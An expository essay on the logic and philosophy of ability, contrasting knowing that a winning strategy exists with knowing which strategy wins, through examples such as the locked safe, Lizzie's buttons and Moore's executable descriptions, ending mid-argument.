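# Having a winning strategy and knowing one: the de dicto and de re distinction for strategies

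## The difference between a winning strategy existing and an agent knowing one

An agent can know that it has a winning strategy, one that guarantees the outcome it wants, without knowing which strategy that is. The agent has knowledge *de dicto* ("about the statement") when it knows that a winning strategy exists, and knowledge *de re* ("about the thing") when there is a particular strategy that it knows to be winning. Logicians and computer scientists took these terms from the philosophy of language and applied them to games and planning, where the question is usually whether an agent can bring something about.

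A person stands in front of a safe whose five-digit code they do not know. If they enter a wrong code, the vault door closes and locks them in. The possible codes run from 00000 to 99999, so there are 100,000 plans of the form "type this code", and exactly one opens the safe. The person knows all of this, but can open the safe only by a lucky guess, with a chance of one in 100,000.

The example comes from *Constructive Knowledge*, a paper by Jamroga and Ågotnes on the logic of ability. In their version, the person is a robber and a banker has set the safe's code to 23087. Typing 23087 would work, and the robber knows that some code would open the safe, but not which one. Jamroga and Ågotnes conclude that he lacks the ability to open it for sure. In a looser sense of "can", anyone able to type can open the safe, but that sense is not relevant to the safe's security.

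### States, strategies and knowledge

A state is one way things might be, specified in every detail that matters to the problem. In the safe example, there is one state for each possible code. A strategy is a rule for what the agent does in every situation it may meet, and a winning strategy is one that brings about the goal whatever the other agents and the environment do. So if the banker might come back early from lunch and change the code, a plan that works only while he is away is not a winning strategy.

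Whether a strategy wins usually depends on the state. "Type 23087" wins in the state where the code is 23087 and loses in the other 99,999. The statement win(s) means "strategy s wins from the current state", so it can be true in one state and false in another.

Two states are indistinguishable for an agent if it cannot tell which one it is in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives an example. Zoe cannot see her yard, but she hears well. The hen in the yard clucks all the time, and any dog there never barks. Zoe can rule out every state without a hen, but she cannot distinguish the state with a hen and a dog from the state with only a hen.

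Logicians use this relation to define knowledge. An agent knows a statement φ, written K φ, if φ is true in every state that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. Zoe knows that there is a hen, because there is a hen in both of the states she still considers possible, but she does not know whether there is a dog. The approach goes back to the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. *Beyond knowing that* (Wang 2016) describes his notion of knowledge as the elimination of uncertainty.

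Under this definition, whatever the agent knows is true, because the actual state is always among those it cannot rule out. The agent also knows everything that follows from what it knows, an idealisation called logical omniscience. This idealisation is harmless in the safe example, where nothing is hard to work out, but it is a serious problem when the difficulty is in the reasoning itself.

### The same symbols in a different order

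The two kinds of knowledge now look like this:

- *De dicto:* K ∃s win(s). The agent knows that there is a strategy that wins.
- *De re:* ∃s K win(s). There is a strategy that the agent knows to win.

The two formulas contain the same symbols in a different order. Logicians call this a difference of scope, because the quantifier "there is a strategy" can stand inside or outside the knowledge operator K. By the definition of K, the *de dicto* formula is true when every state the agent cannot rule out has some strategy that wins there, possibly a different one in each state. The *de re* formula is true when a single strategy wins in all of those states.

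The letter s has to range over strategies that the agent can follow, called uniform strategies, which prescribe the same action in states the agent cannot tell apart. Otherwise "if the code is 00000, type 00000; if it is 00001, type 00001; and so on" would be a single strategy that wins whatever the code is, and the person at the safe would count as knowing how to open it.

Jamroga and Ågotnes shrink the safe to two possible codes, 0 and 1, and at that size the whole matter fits in a table.

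| | The code is 0 | The code is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Type 0 | safe opens | vault locks |
| Type 1 | vault locks | safe opens |
| Type nothing | safe stays shut | safe stays shut |

The columns are the two states, which the person cannot tell apart. The *de dicto* formula, K ∃s win(s), is true if each column has a winning strategy. Typing 0 wins if the code is 0, and typing 1 wins if the code is 1, so the person knows that some strategy wins. The *de re* formula, ∃s K win(s), is true only if there is a row where the safe opens in both columns. There is no such row, so the formula is false, and the step from *de dicto* to *de re* is invalid.

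In the other direction, an agent who knows that a particular strategy wins always knows that some strategy wins. If the agent knows that strategy t wins, then by the definition of knowledge, t wins in every state the agent cannot rule out. Some strategy therefore wins in each of those states, so the agent knows that some strategy wins. In the table, if a row has "safe opens" all the way across, then every column contains a "safe opens".

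With so few options, the contrast can be stated without quantifiers. The person knows that either typing 0 works or typing 1 works, but they don't know that typing 0 works and they don't know that typing 1 works. *Dynamic Term-Modal Logic for Epistemic Social Network Dynamics (Extended Version)* (2019) describes this shortcut as workable but unprincipled, because it requires a new formula for each set of circumstances. For the full-sized safe, the formula would be 100,000 clauses long.

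Not knowing what state they are in does not by itself prevent the person from knowing a winning strategy. Naumov and Tao (2017), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, begin with a traveller at a fork, where a sign says that one road leads to prosperity and the other to death. Like the person at the two-code safe, she knows that one of her two choices is the good one but not which. Naumov and Tao then change the map so that the left road leads to prosperity in both of the states she cannot tell apart. She still does not know which state she is in, but she now knows how to get to prosperity, because going left wins in both. A master code would do the same for the person at the safe. So would removing the penalty for a wrong entry, since they could then try every code in turn until the door opened, and they would know in advance that this strategy wins without knowing the code.

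A strategy may also include finding things out. In an example from *Strategically Knowing How* (Fervari, Herzig and colleagues, 2017), a doctor wants to cure a patient's pain but does not know whether the patient has a certain allergy. Without the allergy, pills cure the pain and surgery is not an option. With it, pills may do nothing but surgery is certain to work. If the doctor cannot test for the allergy, the knowledge is only *de dicto*, because the doctor knows that some treatment works but not which one. If a test is available, "test first, operate if the result is positive, give pills if it is negative" is a single strategy that the doctor knows will succeed. Fervari and colleagues define knowing how to achieve a goal in the same way. There must be a strategy that the agent can carry out and knows will end after finitely many steps with the goal achieved.

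In a formal language that has one symbol for "knows" and another for "can", it is easy to express the wrong kind of knowledge. Putting "knows" in front of "can" gives "the agent knows that it can", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this captures only *de dicto* knowledge. *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (2026) gives an example from games on a network in which a blocker cuts links to keep a runner from reaching a goal. The blocker knows that the runner is at one of two points, but not which one, and has to choose which of the two last links to cut. It might choose badly and lose, but in the older logic of knowledge and ability, the formula for "the blocker knows it can win" is still true.

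Belardinelli (2014), in *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies*, adds a quantifier over strategies to the language, so that it can stand on either side of the knowledge operator K. In his example, a guessing game, player A secretly picks 0 or 1, then player B picks 0 or 1, and B wins if the numbers differ. Whatever A has picked, B knows that a winning move exists but doesn't know which move it is. Belardinelli concludes that an agent needs to know a strategy *de re* for it to be effective.

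### Spies, and knowing who somebody is

The Latin labels are medieval. In a passage of the *Summa Theologiae* reproduced in the blog post *De re and de dicto* (2012), Thomas Aquinas applies them to the claim that everything God knows is necessary. He calls the claim false when it is read *de re*, as a claim about each thing God knows. The *de dicto* reading is the harmless claim that, necessarily, if God knows a thing, then it is so.

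The modern discussion starts with *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956), by the American philosopher W. V. Quine. "Ralph believes that someone is a spy" can mean that Ralph believes there are spies, or that there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy. Quine calls the difference vast. Most people believe that there are spies but do not suspect anyone in particular. He makes the same point about a man who wants a sloop, who may want a particular boat or just "relief from slooplessness". Quine called the two readings "notional" and "relational", but later works, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction*, use his spy sentences to introduce the terms "de dicto" and "de re".

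Quine saw a problem with moving the quantifier outside. Ralph has seen a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously and takes him for a spy. He has also seen a gray-haired pillar of the community at the beach, and is sure that this man is no spy. They are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt. Whether Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy seems to depend on how one describes Ortcutt, and then it is unclear what it could mean to say that there *is* someone, apart from any description, whom Ralph believes to be a spy. Quine responded by treating the relational reading as a separate relation between a believer, an object and an attribute. The drawback is that Ralph then believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy and also believes of him that he is not.

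Hintikka dealt with the difficulty by setting a condition on when the quantifier may move in front of the knowledge operator K. In his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief* he analysed "the agent knows who a is" as ∃x K(x = a), which says that there is a person whom the agent knows to be a. This formula is true only if the name a picks out the same person in every state the agent cannot rule out. When it does, "the agent knows that a is a spy" implies "there is someone the agent knows to be a spy". The same analysis covers knowing what a password is, or who committed a murder. Bob knows who murdered Dave if there is someone whom Bob knows to have murdered Dave. If the quantifier comes after K instead, Bob knows only that somebody murdered Dave.

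The analysis carries over to strategies with little change. Wang reports Hintikka's example "I know whom every young mother should trust", where the answer is "her own mother". The speaker knows a function from young mothers to people. A strategy is also a function, from situations to actions, and ∃s K win(s) is Hintikka's formula with strategies in place of people. Quine's worry is smaller here, because the Ortcutt problem doesn't arise as long as each strategy comes as a list of actions. "Typing 23087", for example, stands for the same keystrokes in every state. "Typing the correct code" fails Hintikka's condition because the keystrokes vary from state to state.

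Whether someone knows which thing is meant depends, however, on what counts as identifying it. Hintikka wrote that the criteria for knowing who somebody is "are highly variable", a remark that Aloni takes as her starting point in *Knowing-who in quantified epistemic logic*. She imagines two cards lying face down, the Ace of Hearts and the Ace of Spades. You win $10 if you choose the Ace of Hearts and lose $10 if you choose the Ace of Spades. If someone asks you about the rules, you know that the winning card is the Ace of Hearts. But if you have to take a card, you don't know which one wins, because you don't know whether it is on the left or the right. Aloni therefore makes the truth of "knows which" relative to a way of identifying the cards, by suit or by position. Judging an agent's ability requires the identification the agent can act on, which in this example is position.

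### What may be missing, and in what order to ask

An agent can know that a winning strategy exists without knowing which strategy it is, because it lacks either information or the ability to compute the answer. The person at the safe lacks information and cannot work out the code just by thinking. In chess, the obstacle may be computation, since both players see the entire board but a player may still be unable to work out which move wins.

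Jamroga and Ågotnes distinguish four levels of ability. From strongest to weakest, an agent may know a winning strategy, know only that there is one it could carry out, have one without knowing it, or be in a position where it might merely happen to behave in the right way. Each level implies the next but not the one before, so it saves work to test an ability claim at the weakest level first, because an agent that lacks that level also lacks the stronger ones.

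1. What does "can" mean in the claim? If it means only that the agent might happen to do the right thing, the person at the safe passes, and the remaining questions don't arise.
2. Is there a strategy that wins whatever the others do, and that the agent could follow without telling apart states that look the same to it? Before the banker has chosen a code there is none. Once he has chosen, there is one.
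3. Does the agent know that there is such a strategy? Somebody who suspects that the keypad is disconnected does not, even if it works perfectly.
4. Is there a particular strategy that the agent knows to win, under a description it can act on? Here the person at the safe fails.
5. If the agent is a group, which of its members have to know the strategy, and do they have to know that the others know it?
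6. If the agent has all the information it needs, can it also work out the strategy with the time and computing power it has?

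## Finding out which sense of "can" a claim uses

Like the robber in the vault, Maisy wants to open a safe but doesn't know the combination, which is 448-961-5237. Most people would say she can't open it, but in a looser sense she can, because she can dial that number. *Ability and possibility* (Schwarz 2020) uses this example to argue that "can" has two readings. Two people may therefore agree on every fact about Maisy and the safe but disagree about whether she can open it.

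### Two older analyses and where they fail

In the 1970s David Lewis and Angelika Kratzer proposed that "S can do A" is true if S does A in at least one accessible possible world. A possible world is like a state, except that it also includes what everybody goes on to do. It is accessible if it agrees with the actual world on the facts the speakers hold fixed, such as a person's strength and surroundings. This analysis works well for Kratzer's example "Hydrangeas can grow here", which is true if the soil and climate are compatible with hydrangeas growing.

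For Maisy, it makes the sentence true too easily. Her hands and the safe are compatible with her dialling 448-961-5237, so in some accessible world she dials it and opens the safe. Excluding that world would also make "Maisy can dial 448-961-5237" false, though it is clearly true.

*Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan 2016) raises the same problem with Susie, a small child who hardly ever hits a dartboard. A bullseye is compatible with her build and circumstances, but "Susie can hit the bullseye on this throw" is not clearly true. Counting only fairly normal worlds does not solve the problem, because a limit strict enough to exclude the bullseye would also exclude things Susie can do. She speaks English, so she can say "The world is everything that is the case", although for a small child that would be at least as abnormal as a bullseye.

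The conditional analysis, which G. E. Moore defended in 1912, is stricter. It holds that S can do A when S would do A if S tried. Maisy would almost certainly fail if she tried to open the safe, so the sentence about her is false on this analysis. But suppose that, by luck, the first combination she would try is 448-961-5237. Then she would open the safe if she tried, so on this analysis she can open it, although she knows no more than before. Phobias are also a problem for the analysis. A person with a pathological fear of red candy might well get a piece if he tried to take one, but he can't bring himself to try.

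After the event, luck does seem to be enough for ability. In *Does Success Entail Ability?*, Boylan observes that if a terrible player hits the bullseye by a fluke, it is hard to deny afterwards that he was able to hit it on that throw. It also sounds absurd to say "I can't hit the bullseye on this shot, but I will". Before the throw, though, "I can hit the bullseye" sounds like a claim to have the throw under control. Boylan suggests that the truth of an ability claim depends on what will happen if the agent acts. Before the throw, that is still open, so the claim is neither true nor false.

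Mandelkern (2023), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, argues that any success, however lucky, proves ability. Suppose Susie hits one bullseye in a thousand throws, and there is a 50% chance she will throw at 3 pm. The chance that she hits a bullseye at 3 pm is 0.05%, but the natural answer to "What is the chance that she can?" is still 0.1%. If ability required control, the answer should be zero, since Susie certainly has no control over hitting bullseyes. The evidence consists of Mandelkern's own intuitions and some informal polling, so it is suggestive at best. Either way, past-tense claims about ability are a poor guide for planning. If Maisy opens a safe by guessing the combination, people will say she was able to open it, but that doesn't mean anyone should have relied on her to do it.

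### Effective and transparent ability

Schwarz keeps the possible-worlds framework and locates the difference in what counts as doing the act. Sometimes any way of opening the safe counts, even an accidental one, and sometimes accidents don't count. He calls the first kind of ability effective and the second transparent. For an agent facing a particular choice, he defines both in terms of her volitional state, which is roughly what she intends or, all things considered, wants to do:

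- *Effective ability:* some change in the agent's volitional state, among those available to her, would cause her to do the act.
- *Transparent ability:* there is an available change V such that (i) V would cause her to do the act, and (ii) she knows that V would cause her to do it, provided that the act is under her volitional control at all.

The word "available" excludes intentions that the agent can't bring herself to form, such as those a phobia prevents. Maisy has the effective ability to open the safe, because intending to dial 448-961-5237 would cause her to open it. She lacks the transparent ability, because she doesn't know which intention would lead her to open it.

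How people understand a "can" claim depends partly on which reading is worth stating. Almost anyone can turn a dial, so the effective reading of "Maisy can open the safe" is trivial, and people hear the transparent one. But they hear the effective reading of "Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds", because being able to do something that amounts to running that time is already remarkable. They don't take it to mean that he can choose to finish in exactly 9.58 seconds.

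Another of Schwarz's examples is Cyril, who doesn't know the first ten digits of π. He can utter the numerals in any order, including 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3, so he has the effective ability to recite the digits. He lacks the transparent ability because he doesn't know that this sequence is the right one. Schwarz says that Cyril, like Maisy, lacks "plain old information". But unlike the safe's combination, the digits of π could not have been different. If knowledge means truth in every state the agent can't rule out, Cyril already counts as knowing the digits, because they are the same in every state. Schwarz's account therefore requires the everyday notion of knowledge, on which people can be ignorant of mathematics.

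Clause (ii) includes "provided that" to handle the case of Dotty, who is in a room with one unlocked door that she has good reason to believe is locked. She can open the door just by deciding to, but she doesn't know that deciding to would work. She does know that if opening the door is in her power, then deciding to open it will succeed, and the definition requires only this conditional knowledge.

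In another version, the room has three doors. Dotty believes all of them are locked, but one is not. If she tries a locked door, an alarm rings and the unlocked door locks too. Even if someone told her she could get out, she would not know which door to try. She can leave only by luck, so her ability is effective but not transparent.

Dotty's first room also shows that transparent ability is not quite the same as *de re* knowledge of a winning strategy. If a change in volitional state is read as a decision to follow a strategy, the definition becomes

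∃s (win(s) ∧ K(∃t win(t) → win(s))).

An agent has transparent ability when some strategy wins and she knows of that strategy that it wins if any does. If she also knows *de dicto* that some strategy wins, then she knows that this one wins, which is *de re* knowledge. *De re* knowledge is therefore transparent ability plus *de dicto* knowledge.

| | Effective ability | Transparent ability | Knows *de dicto* | Knows *de re* |
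|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maisy at the safe | yes | no | yes | no |
| Maisy, once she learns the combination | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Dotty, one door | yes | yes | no | no |
| Dotty, three doors | yes | no | no | no |

Schwarz later refines the definition to handle a case involving a brain scanner. Suppose that as soon as Maisy forms the intention to dial the right number, the scanner tells her that she is about to open the safe. She would then open it knowingly, but intuitively she still can't open it, because her knowledge comes from the scanner. The final definition requires the decision itself to give the agent good reason to believe that she will do the act, and still requires the act to be under her control.

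Transparent ability does not require skill. If a time traveller tells a novice that her next dart will hit the bullseye, Schwarz thinks that she can hit it even in the transparent sense. Santorio, in *Ability as Dependence Modality*, discusses a similar case but leans toward the opposite view. Ben is a mediocre player whose friend, a magician, will guide his dart to the target as soon as it leaves his hand. Santorio finds a reading on which Ben is still not able to hit the target, because the result doesn't depend on anything about him. If the magician is certain to help, throwing is a winning strategy for Ben, and once he hears about the magician he knows it *de re*. If Santorio is right, the English word "able" sometimes requires more than knowing a winning strategy *de re*.

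### What an agent ought to do

Philosophers often say that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. Schwarz asks which "can" this is. Suppose that Maisy could prevent a tragedy by opening the safe, without significant sacrifice, and that nothing else she could do would be nearly as good. She even knows that some intention she could form would open it. If effective ability were enough to make opening the safe one of her options, she would have a duty to open it. That seems wrong, and nobody would blame her for failing.

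Schwarz explains this by saying that a judgement about what someone ought to do works as advice. "Open the safe" is useless advice to Maisy because she doesn't know how to follow it. An adviser who knows the combination could sensibly tell her to dial 448-961-5237, and given all the facts, that may be what she ought to do. By contrast, an adviser who knows that the door in Dotty's one-door room is unlocked can simply tell her to open it, even though she thinks it is locked. Schwarz concludes that the options among which an agent ought to choose are the acts she can do transparently.

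One could reply that Maisy does have a duty to open the safe but is blameless for not doing it. Schwarz thinks this gives up the connection between "ought" and advice, though he allows that much of his account would survive if it were about blame instead. His argument relies on that connection, and someone who thinks that duties depend solely on outcomes has little reason to accept it. "Ought" also has two readings. If a set of rules requires Maisy to dial 448-961-5237, then in one sense she ought to open the safe, since dialling that number amounts to opening it.

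A good way to test a claim is to turn it into an instruction to the agent, using the same words and adding nothing. If she would then know what to do, the claim is true in the transparent sense. If she would also need to be told something else, such as the combination to a safe, her ability is at most effective.

### Lizzie's hundred buttons

Mandelkern and colleagues start from the conditional analysis and change what the agent has to try. On their act conditional analysis, S can do A if there is some practically available action B such that S would do A if S tried to do B. B may be A itself or a different action. For example, trying to breathe normally would make David breathe oddly, but he can breathe normally for the next five minutes because he would do so if he tried to work on a paper.

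The answer then depends on which actions are practically available. Roughly, an action is practically available if S could reasonably choose it in order to do A, or in order not to do A. For this, S must usually know that the action is a way of doing A, or of not doing A, given some description of the situation.

Mandelkern and colleagues credit the test case to the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Lizzie faces a hundred buttons, exactly one of which wins a prize. She has one try and doesn't know which button wins. Suppose it is the seventh. Pressing it would win, but Lizzie doesn't know that, so pressing it is not practically available to her relative to the goal of winning. Winning the prize is practically available, since she knows that winning is a way of winning, but there is no guarantee that she would win if she tried. "Lizzie can win the prize" is therefore not clearly true. "Lizzie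 can press the seventh button" is true, because she knows that pressing the seventh button is a way of pressing it.

A bystander could still say that Lizzie can win and just has to press the seventh button. Mandelkern and colleagues call this the objective reading, because it describes her situation using all the relevant facts, not only those she knows. This reading still requires more than a chance of success. Smith, an expert dart player, doesn't know that today's darts are heavier than usual. It is true that he is able to hit the bullseye and just has to compensate for the weight. The same claim about Susie would not be clearly true, because nothing she could try would reliably produce a bullseye.

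There is a tempting argument that Lizzie can win after all:

1. Lizzie can press the first button, she can press the second, and so on up to the hundredth.
2. One of these is the winning button.
3. So she can press the winning button.
4. So she can win.

If "can" means effective ability throughout, the argument is sound, because she can press the seventh button and pressing it wins. If "can" means transparent ability, the first premise is still true, but the third line doesn't follow. To press the winning button transparently, she would have to know which button wins, and the premises don't establish that she does.

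Mandelkern and colleagues accept the inference and explain why it feels persuasive. Naming the buttons one by one makes pressing each of them count as practically available, so someone who had denied that Lizzie can win could reasonably take that back. But they also imagine her on a falling plane, where one of a hundred buttons turns on the autopilot and the others ignite the fuel. The crew asks whether anyone can turn on the autopilot, and Lizzie answers "I can!" The crew could rightly blame her for this once they learned that she doesn't know which button to press, and she couldn't defend her answer with the four-step argument.

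Schwarz doubts that the two readings differ in whose information counts. Information in an "if" clause can change what someone ought to do in the subjective sense. But "If the combination is 448-961-5237, then Maisy can open the safe" is, on its most natural reading, as false as "Maisy can open the safe". Dotty's case is also a problem for this idea, because her transparent ability depends on the door being unlocked, which she doesn't know.

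Kearl and Wallace give a more recent reply in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*. Mari has a phobia of red candy, but her therapist has misled her into believing that she doesn't. As far as she knows, taking a piece is reasonable, so on the subjective reading the act conditional analysis seems to imply that she can take one, even though she can't even try. The objective reading avoids this, but they argue that it does so only by taking for granted the agent's ability to perform basic actions such as trying or deciding. That is a serious gap in a theory of what ability is, which is their concern. It matters less for whether an agent has a winning strategy, because a description of that problem normally starts by listing the actions the agent can take.

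### Drawing a red card

In 1976, Anthony Kenny objected to the possible-worlds analysis with the example of a shuffled pack of cards lying face down. You can draw a card that is red or black, since any card will do. But it seems that you can't draw a red card, at least not in a single try, and you can't draw a black one either. The possible-worlds analysis does not allow this combination. If you draw a red or black card in some accessible world, then in that world you draw a red card or a black one, so the analysis implies that you can draw a red card or that you can draw a black one.

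The logician Mark Brown replied in *On the Logic of Ability* (1988) by using two quantifiers where Lewis and Kratzer use one. On his account, you can do A if you have an option that leads to A in every world it might bring about. Drawing the top card leads to a red card in some worlds and a black card in others, but to a red or black card in all of them. So you can draw a red or black card even though you can neither draw a red one nor draw a black one. Mandelkern traces a line of later theories back to Brown, all of which combine possibility with necessity in this way. The table for the two-code safe has the same pattern, since a single row had to win in every column.

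But the reply depends on which worlds count. The pack is already shuffled, so if the top card is the queen of hearts, drawing it leads to a red card in every world that keeps the actual order. Brown's formula agrees with Kenny only if it also covers worlds with other orders that the player can't rule out. The worlds then represent the player's ignorance, and the "can" is close to Schwarz's transparent one.

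Mandelkern and colleagues object that Brown's account gives the wrong meaning to "cannot but". "Ginger cannot but eat another cookie" means that she will eat one whatever she tries. On Brown's account it means that none of her options rules out her eating one, which is much weaker. Mandelkern and colleagues prefer to say that "you can draw a red card or you can draw a black card" is true, even though it may be indeterminate which half is true.

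According to Schwarz, both narrower claims are true and trivial in the effective sense. In the transparent sense, both can be false while the broader claim is true, because deciding to draw a card gives you reason to believe that it will be red or black, but no reason to believe that it will be red.

Boylan's darts example is harder to explain away. He imagines that he is a bad player who never misses the board but often hits the bottom half when aiming for the top. If the board is divided into a million tiny regions, he knows that he will hit at least one. If success were enough for ability, there would be a particular region that he can hit on this throw, which would be an incredible boast for such a player. Unlike the order of the cards, where the dart will land is not yet settled, so the difficulty is not just that he lacks information.

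### Knowing how

*De re* knowledge of a strategy sounds like knowing how to do something, and philosophers disagree about whether knowing how implies being able. According to Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson (2001), you know how to do something if there is some way of doing it that you know to be a way for you to do it. They add that you must know this under a "practical mode of presentation", a form suited to action. In their definition, as in *de re* knowledge of a strategy, "there is a way" comes before "you know".

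Stanley and Williamson deny that knowing how to do something implies being able to do it, and one of their cases is a pianist who has lost his hands. Boylan (2024), in *Knowing How Is Knowing How You Are (or Could Have Been) Able*, discusses a milder version, in which Rachmaninov permanently damages a finger and can no longer play his Third Piano Concerto. He still seems to know how, because he remembers perfectly how he used to play it. A second case is Alice, a ski instructor who can tell her students exactly what to do but can't do it herself.

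Boylan then changes the stories slightly. Rachmaninov has to choose the programme for a tour that starts in a month, and he hasn't worked out how to play the difficult runs with four fingers on that hand. Now it sounds wrong to say he knows how to play the concerto. If he masters it after months of practice, people will say he relearned how to play it, which would make no sense if he had known how all along. It also seems faintly ridiculous to say Alice knows how to ski while she is falling over on the slope.

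He concludes that "knows how" has two readings. On the indicative reading, which holds all the actual facts fixed, Rachmaninov would have to know a way he can play the concerto as he now is. On the subjunctive reading, he only has to know a way he could play it if his hand were sound. Only the indicative reading implies ability. Both readings also arise when somebody asks at midnight where to buy a newspaper. "I don't know, everything I know of is shut" and "I do know, but unfortunately it's shut" are both honest answers. *De re* knowledge of a winning strategy corresponds to the indicative reading, because the agent has to be able to carry out the strategy. Alice does not have this knowledge, because the strategy she knows is a winning one for somebody else.

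Philosophers also dispute the converse, that ability implies knowing how. Mandelkern and colleagues accept it. Boylan considers a proposed counterexample from Carlotta Pavese, in which Mary, a skilled swimmer, loses her memory of how to swim, though her body is unchanged. She watches a recording of herself and learns that *that* is how she swims, but she would still drown if someone threw her into a pool. Pavese counts her as able to swim without knowing how. Boylan replies that someone who would drown is not able to swim, because ability has an epistemic part as well as a physical one. In Schwarz's terms, Mary's ability is at most effective, and the disagreement is partly about which sense of "able" to use. Whether Mary can act on the description "swim like that" is a separate question.

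### A warning about the labels

The terms *de re* and *de dicto* can mislead here, because writers on ability and writers on knowledge of strategies apply them to different words. In an example from Schwarz, Charley can play the Moonlight Sonata, which is Eddie's favourite piano piece, but he doesn't know that it is Eddie's favourite. "Charley can play Eddie's favourite piece" is true *de re*, because Eddie's favourite piece is something that Charley can play. It is false *de dicto*, because that reading requires him to be able to play the piece under the description "Eddie's favourite", which he can't do. The *de re* reading is the weaker one for ability, but the stronger one for knowledge of strategies.

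In Charley's case the scope is relative to "can". Moving "Eddie's favourite piece" in front of "can" means that the speaker, not Charley, has to identify the piece. In ∃s K win(s) the scope is relative to "knows", so the agent has to identify the strategy. Maisy has an ability *de re*, because she can carry out a winning strategy, dialling 448-961-5237, but she lacks knowledge *de re*.

Even relative to "can", the *de re* reading is sometimes the stronger one. "There is a certain point that I can hit", which Boylan calls an incredible boast, has its quantifier in front of "can" and is stronger than "I can hit some point or other". Schwarz also points out that scope can't fully explain the two senses of "can", because "Maisy can open the safe" has the same ambiguity but contains no relevant description whose scope could change. It is safer to ignore the *de re* or *de dicto* label and ask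 what the agent has to know for the claim to be true.

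## Deciding whether the agent's description of a plan is one it can act on

The person at the safe knows that the plan "type the right code" will open it, whatever the code is. They can't act on this plan, because it doesn't tell them which keys to press. Yet it seems to be a particular plan that they know to be a winning one, which would amount to *de re* knowledge.

In the table for the two-code safe, no row wins in both columns. A row labelled "type the right code" would have "safe opens" in every column, but it would not add anything the person can do, since it is the same keystroke as typing 0 in one state and typing 1 in the other. So we have to decide which descriptions are allowed to label a row before we check whether a plan wins in every column.

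### The shortest spy

The American philosopher David Kaplan raised the same problem about belief in the late 1960s. Quine's Ralph believes that there are spies, though he suspects nobody in particular. Suppose he also believes that no two spies are exactly the same height. Then he believes that the shortest spy is a spy. If we could move any description in front of "believes", it would follow that there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy. The difference Quine called vast would disappear, because almost everyone who believes in spies would count as suspecting a particular person.

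Kaplan let a description move only if it represents somebody to Ralph. It must denote the person, Ralph must have got it from that person in a suitable way, such as by seeing them, and it must be vivid, which means roughly that it gives the person a substantial part in Ralph's picture of the world. According to Cohen (2008), "the shortest spy" fails because it does not represent anyone to Ralph. Cohen adds that Ralph might suspect a man he saw on the 72 bus, who happens to be the shortest spy. Then there would be someone Ralph believes to be a spy, but only because Ralph saw him on the bus.

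"The shortest spy" and "the right code" have the same defect. Each description uses the property that the agent is looking for, so anyone can know that it fits without knowing who the spy is or what the code is. For plans, the vividness of a description doesn't determine whether the agent can act on it. Suppose the robber knows that the code is the zip code of the banker's childhood home, and has studied photographs of the house and the street. He can picture the place vividly but still can't type the code. If he learns instead that the code is 23087, he can type it without knowing where the number comes from.

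### Which card wins

Hintikka's condition for moving a description in front of K does better than vividness because it excludes "typing the right code", but it assumes it is clear when a thing in one state is the same as a thing in another. Aloni, in *Individual Concepts in Modal Predicate Logic*, shows that the usual treatment of sameness is too rigid. If x simply stands for the same individual in every state, then George IV cannot make the ordinary mistake of meeting one man twice and taking him for two different men. Aloni avoids this problem with methods of identification that vary with the context. Formally, each method is a conceptual cover, a set of ways of picking things out such that, in each state, exactly one of them picks out each thing.

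Two cards lie face down, and the Ace of Hearts wins. There are two natural covers, or ways of identifying the cards, one by position (left, right) and one by suit (hearts, spades).

| | Ace of Hearts on the left | Ace of Hearts on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Take the left card | win | lose |
| Take the right card | lose | win |
| Take the Ace of Hearts | win | win |

The last row wins in both columns, but it does not belong in the table, because a player who has to take a card can only choose it by position. It might belong if the player instead called out a suit and a dealer who could see the faces handed over the card. The player could then ask for the Ace of Hearts, which would win in both states.

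### Descriptions an agent can execute

Between 1977 and 1985, the computer scientist Robert Moore worked out what kind of description an agent can act on. Designers of planning programs at the time usually assumed that an agent could achieve a goal if it was physically able to perform an action that would bring the goal about. In *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action* (1980), Moore points out that by this standard anyone can open a safe, since anyone is physically able to dial its combination.

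Moore credits John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes as the first researchers in artificial intelligence to notice the problem, in 1969. They introduced a function that gives a person's *idea* of the combination of a safe. You can always dial your own idea of the combination, since you know what your idea is. If your idea is the actual combination, dialling it opens the safe, so you can open the safe.

Moore objects that, by McCarthy and Hayes's reasoning, anybody who knows how to dial combinations could open a safe, whether or not they knew its combination. If the combination is 11L-22R-33L, then dialling 11L-22R-33L opens the safe, and anybody who knows how to dial combinations can feasibly do that. Moore also objects that their method needs a separate function for each kind of thing a person may have an idea of, such as idea-of-combination and idea-of-telephone-number. McCarthy and Hayes would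 have preferred one general function, but they also wanted to be able to replace any expression with another that stands for the same thing. With a general function and this kind of replacement, if two safes happened to have the same combination, a person's idea of one safe's combination would have to be the same as their idea of the other's.

An obvious alternative is to list "knows the combination" among the preconditions of dialling, in the same way that a planning program lists being next to the safe. Making a telephone call would then have "knows the number" on its list, and pushing a block to a place would have "knows where the place is". Moore thinks that such lists hide what these cases have in common, which is that the agent has to know what action to take. He replaces them with a single condition. An agent can achieve a goal by carrying out a description d if

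- the agent knows which action d describes, and
- the agent knows that performing this action will achieve the goal.

With s ranging over actions, the condition is

∃s K(d = s ∧ win(s)).

Moore's condition implies ∃s K win(s), so an agent that meets the condition knows *de re* of some action that it wins. The clause d = s adds that the agent recognises this action as the one d describes.

Moore normally requires the agent to have an executable description of action d in order to know which action d is. He compares this to a computer program, which is an executable description of a computation for the machine that runs it. In his logic, executable descriptions are rigid designators, Saul Kripke's term for expressions that denote the same thing in every possible world. "321-1234" is a rigid designator, but "Mary's telephone number" is not. If John knows only that Bill and Mary have the same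 telephone number, he can correctly say that Bill's number is Mary's number, but he can't call either of them.

Suppose now that John is standing in front of a safe and knows its combination. Moore's argument that John can open it runs as follows:

1. Some particular combination, call it C, is the combination of the safe in every state that John can't rule out.
2. Dialling C on this safe is the same action in all of those states. So "dial the combination" describes one action, and John knows which.
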